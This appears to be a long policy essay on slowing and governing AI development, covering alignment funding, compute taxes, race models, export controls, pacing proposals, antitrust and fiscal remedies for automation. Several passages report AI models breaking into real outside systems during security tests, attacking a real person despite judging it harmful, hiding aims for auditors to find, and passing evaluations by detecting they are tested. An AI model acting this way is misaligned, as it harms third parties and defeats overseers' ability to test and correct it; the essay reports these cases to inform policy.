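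Vaccines take longer to develop and deliver than software patches. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and factories then had to make billions of doses. The G7 governments have backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days. If infections doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, 100 cases would become more than 1.6 million in 100 days. Detection, respirators and cleaner air would have to slow the spread until the vaccine arrived.

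A biological attack is easier to stop before it starts than a cyberattack. The attacker has to obtain materials and equipment and have practical skill, while a cyberattacker may need only a computer. Screening DNA orders is therefore unusually good value, provided that it also covers suppliers in other countries.

The difference also affects what research governments should fund. Finding a software flaw is useful because someone can usually repair it, even if late, whereas a new way to make a disease more dangerous could help attackers for years before anyone develops a treatment. A biodefence programme that paid for thousands of discoveries, as the software searches of 2026 did, could therefore leave people less safe than having no programme.

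## Can taxes, research funding or a slower pace reduce the risk of misaligned AI?

Screening, patches and vaccines help against people who misuse a model, but they help less when the model itself does things nobody asked for. Models have already done this outside the laboratory. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

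A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins but would not have made the models more careful. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it replayed a separate incident, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

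Developers try to prevent this with alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as they intend. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods do better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their results in separate audits.

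Governments can pay for more research into methods that carry over to new situations. They can also slow AI development to give researchers more time to find these methods.

### Is money what limits alignment research?

Grants suit work that no company would pay for, such as checking whether a rival's safety method works. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering up to £1 million per project and computing credits. Officials have to choose which projects to fund, as they do with grants for new drugs.

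A tax credit leaves that choice to companies. Suppose a 20% credit leads a developer to raise its spending on alignment research from $450 million to $500 million. If the credit covers all of that spending, taxpayers pay $100 million for $50 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $10 million, but officials would have to know what the company would have spent anyway. Under either credit, they would also have to decide what counts as alignment research, since a company could give that label to much of the work of making a chatbot follow instructions. Universities and charities, which mostly pay no income tax, would get nothing from an ordinary credit.

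Public computing power would help researchers who have good ideas but cannot afford large experiments. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) price one high-end Nvidia chip at $30,000, so the chips for a public cluster of 10,000 would cost $300 million, not counting buildings and electricity. Safety teams inside companies can also lack computing power. OpenAI reportedly gave one of its safety teams far less than it had promised.

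American public spending is low enough that more money would probably help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. But funding does not give researchers access to the newest models. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed, and a grant would not have given it the model's weights or training data.

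Funders also lack a good test of success. No existing tool can check a model's alignment the way a proof checker can verify software. If a government offered $1 billion for an aligned model, it would have to pay whoever passed its tests, and a misaligned model can pass if it detects signs that it is being tested. Prizes could still work for narrower tasks, such as finding an aim that another team has hidden in a model.

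Public money may be most useful for long-term research. Lindsey's team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. That is sensible for a company that expects much stronger models soon, and it leaves longer projects for governments to fund. Those projects will help only if they finish in time for the models they are meant to make safer.

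### What if the same research also makes models more capable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. It reduced harmful answers and also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI now wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision to "advance both deep learning and alignment", in Lehane's words. Lehane adds that if meeting certain safety standards requires slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first.

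Research of this kind can increase or reduce the time available for safety. If a programme brings a reliable alignment method forward by twelve months and dangerous capabilities forward by nine, society gains three months. If it brings the method forward by only six months, society loses three, even though the programme produced real safety research.

Companies also have good commercial reasons to do such work themselves, so a grant for it may add little. Governments would do better to start with work that nobody can sell, such as searching models for hidden aims, testing whether they resist shutdown, and repeating the experiments behind companies' safety claims.

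### Could a tax slow development by the right amount?

A corrective tax charges a company for the harm its activity causes to others. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the idea in 1920, and carbon taxes are the usual modern example. Unlike a tax meant to raise revenue, a corrective tax can succeed even if it collects very little. Ideally, the tax equals the harm to others from one more unit of the activity, so the company goes ahead only if the benefit is greater than its own costs plus that harm.

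Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI but describe its probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative". If a training run costs $1 billion and might cause $1 trillion in damage, its expected harm depends on a probability that is hard to estimate.

| Added chance of the disaster | Correct tax | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | The company barely notices |
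| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | The cost of the run doubles |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | The company probably cancels the run |

Informed people could defend any of these rows. Faivre and Cen reply that a government can set the rate below its best estimate and still collect revenue. That is a good answer if the aim is revenue, but a tax far too low will not prevent the disaster.

The government also has to decide what to tax. Faivre and Cen argue that when a harm is hard to reverse, the tax should fall close to where the harm originates, which for frontier AI means training more than everyday use. Computing power is measurable, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. A model that predicts the weather may need as much computing power as one that writes malware. A flat tax would also make alignment experiments more expensive, and an exemption for safety work would have the same labelling problem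 as tax credits. Companies could also move their training abroad or find ways to train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

A limit may work better than a tax when the danger rises steeply past some point. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that in such a case, if regulators misjudge companies' costs, a wrong tax does more damage than a wrong limit. With a tax, a company that is rich or optimistic enough can pay it and go past the danger point.

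Limits on computing power also need careful design. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable computing allowances, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. In many pollution schemes, a company's allowance grows with its output, and the regulator limits only pollution per unit of output. A similar computing scheme would reward companies for getting more out of each chip, which could speed up AI. To slow development, the regulator would have to cap total computing use, for example by giving each company 80% of the computing power it used in a past year. That would favour established firms over newcomers.

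Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set time. Suppose the developer from the liability section, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster and a 10% chance of a near miss, deposits $1 billion for a year. If it loses the deposit only after a disaster, the safeguard that halves the risk saves it $500,000 on average. If it also loses the deposit after a near miss, and the safeguard halves that chance too, it saves about $50 million. That is still well below the safeguard's $200 million cost, but the government would already hold the deposit and would not have to sue a bankrupt company for it.

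A small levy to pay for oversight is easier to justify than a tax meant to set the right pace. A 0.1% charge on the $285.9 billion of private American AI investment in 2025 would have raised about $286 million, more than 28 times the maximum CAISI could receive from its 2026 funding. Faivre and Cen point to the fees tobacco companies pay towards their own federal regulation. They also note that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other laws can need 60 votes in the Senate. Unless Congress reserved the money for oversight, a later Congress could spend it on something else.

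### When does dearer computing power make a race safer?

Making computing power more expensive leaves developers with less of it for both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) built a model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* to work out when the overall effect is good.

In the model, companies race to develop a new AI system. Each buys computing power at price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The results are:

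performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, more capable systems are no harder to make safe.

A company's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. Safety is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or 90%. In the main version any company can cause the disaster, and σ is the chance that none does. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each company loses d. With q as its chance of winning, a company's expected payoff is:

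σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no company could do better by changing only its own choice. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning, but part of the added danger falls on its rivals, so each company chooses less safety than would be best for all of them. When the companies are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

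If a company doubles both kinds of computing power, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θ is large, the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it, so doubling both makes the system more dangerous and halving both makes it safer.

In this example, two companies have α and β both equal to 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1. Each starts with safety odds of nine to one, so the chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Then the price doubles. The third column of the table shows the result if each company halves both kinds of computing power. The last column shows the model's solution when the companies can choose a new division and each loses half the value of the prize in a disaster (d = 0.5).

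| θ | Each company's odds if it halves both | Chance of no disaster if both do so | Chance of no disaster in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 12.7 to 1 | 86.0% | 82.2% |

When θ is 2, doubling the price improves safety by only about one percentage point in equilibrium. The companies cut their safety computing by 53% and their performance computing by 36%, because a company that is already safer gains less from further safety work. Most of the potential benefit is lost to this cut in safety computing, so a government that raised the price would also want a rule that protects safety spending.

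Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which, as models grew, harmlessness and helpfulness improved at similar rates, which suggests a low value. But that experiment studied chatbots, and an agent that can break into other companies' systems may be much harder to make safe. The model also has a single round and no new entrants, and its creators checked their claims by computer at many test points but did not prove them.

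In the model, a modest subsidy can increase the danger even if it goes to the most careful company, because a rival that can still compete may respond by neglecting safety. If the favoured company is only slightly more careful than its rival, helping it often makes everyone less safe. A very large subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can barely compete and it can concentrate on safety. This last result assumes that the company cares only about winning and places no extra value on building a powerful system sooner.

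### Is leadership in computing power a safety strategy?

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls American leadership in advanced computing "a frontier safety strategy". It wants the government to strengthen export controls on chips, close loopholes, and invest in computing power, energy and infrastructure. The argument is that a comfortable lead gives a country time to test and govern its models carefully, which it would not have if it were about to be overtaken. OpenAI would benefit commercially from cheaper computing power and weaker foreign competitors.

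The race model partly supports this argument, because a company with a big enough advantage can spend more on safety. But OpenAI's two requests could have opposite effects. Export controls make computing power more expensive for foreign developers, while public investment makes it cheaper for American developers, who are racing each other as well as China. If θ is above the critical value, cheaper computing for all of them makes a disaster more likely.

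Amodei also wants to keep export controls, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei is asking for three export control bills, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz often criticises Anthropic but supports the bills, and agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

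The size of a developer's lead limits how long it can slow down for safety without being overtaken. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the United States led China by nine months and its best company led the next American one by two, that company could wait two months before a domestic rival caught up. The other seven months would be available only if the American companies all slowed down, so export controls cannot make room for much caution without some domestic limit.

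If American AI companies slowed down, they might lose less of their lead over China than it seems. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies made only three months of progress in that time, the nine-month lead would shrink to six months. The article comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown.

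Export controls can also encourage the progress they are meant to prevent. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip rules pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, and give DeepSeek's models as the main example. Other companies can copy these methods, so a chip shortage in one country may speed up development everywhere. This is hard to test, because nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy the best chips since 2022. DeepSeek would also have achieved more with the same methods if it had had more chips, so the controls may still have slowed it overall.

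Another problem is that a company that tries to lead forces its rivals to speed up. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that it lets Anthropic pull rivals towards safer practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, Anthropic is spreading a modest safety improvement while speeding up the whole race.

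A lead may also be too short to allow a long enough slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wants to work with China on safety.

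Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine the suggestion was not "a genuine call to slow down". Export controls could give the United States something to offer China in talks on a slowdown, or they could convince China that the real aim is to keep it behind.

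### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

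The AI Futures Project's model gives a much lower estimate. Lifland reports that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Delaying one stage of the work mostly changes the order of a company's work. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and start the later run with a better design.

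Amodei also proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up. But AI can still speed up research during the wait. As Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

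| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |
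| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

These estimates are not independent, because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock used its model, and the last row comes from the same group. The group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to make small measures look inadequate. The forecasts cover different milestones and depend on guesses about how AI will speed up research. But the difference between a few days and a year is large enough that the ranking is probably right.

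The last measure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then move most of the computing power they use to make models more capable into safety research and serving customers. In one illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. The proposal is cheaper than a shutdown because companies can earn money from chips they would otherwise have used for research. Larsen and Dean still think a year of this would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up stronger and more lasting rules.

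OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help but that companies could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so fails to predict any word containing it. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

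It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished training one group of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If investors were reacting to the delay, caution may cost companies less than they fear, though investors may also have concluded that the delay would change very little.

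OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to install serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

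### Can competitors legally slow down together?

If every leading company slowed down by the same amount, none would fall behind the others. American antitrust law makes that hard to arrange, because an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce or develop can be illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a coordinated pause could count as such an "output restriction". A company that pauses on its own, without even an implied agreement, is unlikely to break the law. Anthropic's delay therefore looks fairly safe legally, while a contract in which several companies promise to stop after a failed test is much riskier.

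AI companies have already been accused in court of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make them, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They claim that such an agreement could harm paying customers. Several chief executives had publicly supported a slower pace that month, but similar opinions alone won't prove an agreement. Even a weak case can lead company lawyers to tell staff to stop discussing safety with rivals.

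The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

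The suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel could use the same exemption. Companies that agree to release new models less often could also charge more for the old ones and spend less on research. A narrow exemption could let companies share warnings and testing methods and agree on a limit on training, while keeping price agreements illegal. A government official could attend the meetings, and the exemption could expire after a year unless Congress renewed it.

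Companies might also slow down without any agreement if each fears a disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They race if that chance is low, but hold back if it is high because each knows that its rival also wants to survive. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects the other to do.

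Two competing companies gain from slowing down together only if the risk of disaster is surprisingly high. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 8% a year if they race and by 4% if they keep to the speed of safety research. If they start level with safety research, slowing down together is better for them only if racing creates a disaster risk above about 4% a year, enough to cancel the extra growth. Faster growth from racing raises that threshold. At a risk of 3%, both would rather race even if the disaster would kill millions of people, because the model includes only the companies' own lost profits. Companies that cared about other people's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

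In this model, funding safety research and slowing development can reinforce each other. When safety research advances faster, a company gives up less growth by not outpacing it, so restraint becomes easier to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race, because each company may race if it expects the other to.

A legal limit would change those expectations and avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow, a far milder measure than the bans on superintelligence some legislators have proposed. The regulator would also need to monitor what companies are developing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company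 that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Monthly audits of computing use could reveal a secret training run while it was still under way.

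## Can income support, wealth funds and new taxes keep institutions stable?

Slower AI development would give workers and governments, as well as safety researchers, more time to adapt. Workers and governments may need it because AI could badly damage institutions even if nobody misuses a model and every model does what its owner wants.

### How could lost wages lead to a catastrophe?

The damage could start in government budgets. Suppose wages make up 60% of an economy and profits the other 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, so it collects 24% of GDP. If AI cuts the wage share to 30%, the government collects only 19.5%, while more people need its help. If the economy also grew by 23%, the government would collect as much money as before. But a richer country tends to want more nurses and teachers, and has to pay them more.

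In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled both effects for the European Union. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger and nobody loses a job, yet budget deficits grow by nearly one percentage point of output. Almost all of the increase comes from income moving from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If governments instead freeze the amount of public services, deficits shrink by 1.5 points. So growth could pay for today's services, but not for the better ones that richer voters would probably demand. Mass unemployment, which the model leaves out, would make this ordinary budget problem much worse.

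Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how such pressures could end in a permanent loss of human control. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people today, though imperfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A government wants healthy, educated citizens because their work pays its taxes, and its police officers can refuse an order to shoot.
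3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role. Companies and states that keep humans in charge fall behind, and a strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI gets better at supplying them.
5. The losses spread. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more automation.
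6. In the end people cannot influence what happens or command enough resources, possibly not even enough land and energy to live on.

This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give everyone else less attention. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

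### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and chips and would receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The few people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to agree to stop. The notes guess that if AI is well aligned, all humans losing control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

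This is a good objection to the last step, but it should give most people little reassurance. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares. If nearly all income came from capital, the other nine-tenths would have to live on the remaining 7%, their homes and savings, and whatever the owners or the state gave them.

Another option in the notes is to wait, because a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. This works only if people still have the power to respond when the problem becomes obvious, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

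Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their livelihoods disappearing would organise, protest and vote for restrictions, which could halt the process. Their resistance could also cause serious conflict, and Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from people reacting to the expected arrival of advanced AI. Resistance would work best early, while the economy still needs the people resisting.

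Norway is a more hopeful precedent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) mentions it as a resource-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund for the public's benefit. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and its government still collects taxes from millions of workers. Its example is therefore evidence that a good political system can survive sudden wealth, but not that such a system can survive once it no longer needs its citizens' labour.

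### How close is the American labour market to this scenario?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 0.13% of American jobs (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). In June, Goldman estimated that AI could eventually displace more than 9% of jobs, or 15 million (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026). The layoffs so far are 1.4% of that number.

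The count misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace workers who leave. Using a model meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. At that rate, displacing 15 million workers would take more than a century.

Companies also choose which reason to give for a layoff, and adopting AI may sound better to investors than losing customers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, Goldman estimates that employment in construction work exposed to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

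AI is already harming some workers. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, and by late October its analysts were warning of effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and older are suffering most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

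All of this is far from the feared scenario, in which labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed near 60% in the United States for more than a century. But today's figures are a poor guide to what happens if AI can do nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified simulation in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. A few years of rising wages therefore would not prove that the danger had passed.

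### How would the main remedies work?

| Remedy | What triggers it | Where the money comes from | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive safety net | A measure of disruption passes a set threshold | Ordinary taxes or borrowing | People who lose work or income |
| Public wealth fund | Nothing, since it can pay out every year | Returns on shares that companies or taxpayers contributed | Every citizen |
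| Consumption tax | People buy goods and services | Consumers, including wealthy owners when they spend | Public services, or equal payments to everyone |
| Tax on AI capital | Someone owns chips, robots or AI systems | The owners | The same |

OpenAI wants governments first to make sure existing programmes can handle many more claims, and then to define extra cash support, training and wage insurance that start automatically. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a marketing manager's salary falls from $80,000 to $50,000 a year, a scheme covering half the loss pays $15,000 a year. Wage insurance suits displaced workers whose earnings take a long time to recover.

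The United States already has a small version of an automatic trigger. Its Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, gives unemployed people more weeks of payments when unemployment in their state passes certain thresholds. The extra weeks can start quickly because Congress does not have to agree on them during the crisis.

Choosing a trigger for AI is harder. Layoffs attributed to AI would be a bad one, since companies decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, and the number fell by 97% between May and October. Broader measures, such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, are harder to manipulate, and displaced workers need help whether or not AI caused their job loss. Eligibility rules matter too. Unemployment insurance usually requires past earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job because firms have stopped hiring receives nothing.

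A safety net could probably handle the job losses in Goldman's forecast. Paying 15 million people $2,000 a month would cost $360 billion a year, or about 1.1% of GDP. A government can borrow that for a few years while people find other work, but not forever if the work never comes back. American unemployment insurance also relies on payroll taxes, which would shrink along with payrolls.

### How large would a wealth fund have to be?

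OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not settle where the fund's money would come from. Gardels cites a separate proposal by Altman that companies above a certain value hand over 2.5% of that value each year in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, while Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, according to Faivre and Cen.

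A $1 trillion fund that pays out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion annually, or about $118 for each of 340 million people. Goldman's figures imply a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. Labour's 60% share of that is about $20 trillion, so the payout would replace 0.2% of labour income.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout at 4% | Per person | Share of current labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $118 | 0.2% |
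| $10 trillion | $400 billion | $1,176 | 2% |
| $50 trillion | $2 trillion | $5,882 | 10% |
| $102 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 | 20% |
| $250 trillion | $10 trillion | $29,412 | 50% |

The last row is impossible today, because American households' combined net worth was about $180 trillion in late 2025. AI companies alone could not finance even a modest fund. If OpenAI gave the fund half its shares, at its spring valuation of $852 billion, the payout would be about $50 a person. The fund would also have to sell some of those shares to make the payment, since fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends.

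The table is too pessimistic about a future with advanced AI, though, because the fund's assets would become more valuable just as wages fell. Suppose the fund owned a tenth of all American capital. Today, ignoring taxes and the cost of replacing old equipment, it would bring in about $3,900 per person a year. If AI doubled GDP and raised capital's share of it from 40% to 90%, the same tenth would bring in about $17,500. If AI fell short of expectations, the payments would stay small, but people would still have their wages.

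In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) value public funds as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. This insurance is much cheaper to buy before investors are sure that AI will transform the economy. If the fund in Altman's scheme kept every share, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28 years.

### What could governments tax instead of wages?

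Korinek and Lockwood show how little a government could rely on taxing labour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, quotes their formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share. The elasticity ε measures how much people cut back their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the most that any tax rate could raise is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 10% when it is 10%.

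Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while human work is losing value but people still do most of the consuming. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, so it reaches rich people who have no wages. Unlike a tax on profits, it doesn't discourage investment. But it collects nothing from owners who never spend their wealth. A founder worth $200 billion who spends $50 million a year would pay $12.5 million a year, and could still use the fortune to control companies and influence politics.

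At a later stage, AI systems might use most of the economy's output to build more AI, so even consumption taxes would raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut. If a government takes too much of the AI capital each year, little remains to grow, and if it takes too little, people alive now get almost nothing. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. Brookings discloses on its page for Korinek's *Public finance in the age of AI* that he has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the analysis.

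Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) focus more on capital in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect chips and robots to become the scarcest input once AI can do all the thinking, so nearly all income would go to whoever owns them. Only policies that share this ownership or its returns would then reduce inequality for long. Korinek and Lockwood also turn to taxing capital once AI dominates the economy, so the two papers partly agree. Both approaches are difficult for countries whose AI and chips belong to foreigners. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners supply the new capital, European deficits rise even when governments freeze public services.

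Governments could also tax tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists objections from the writer Dave Friedman. Companies define their own tokens and could make them larger to reduce the tax, and a tax on domestic providers would favour foreign ones. Prices have also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a tax of $1 per million tokens would rise from 10% of a $10 price to 2,000% of a five-cent price within a year. Setting the tax as a percentage of the sale price avoids that problem. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to final consumers, so that it works like an ordinary sales tax and does not penalise businesses for using AI.

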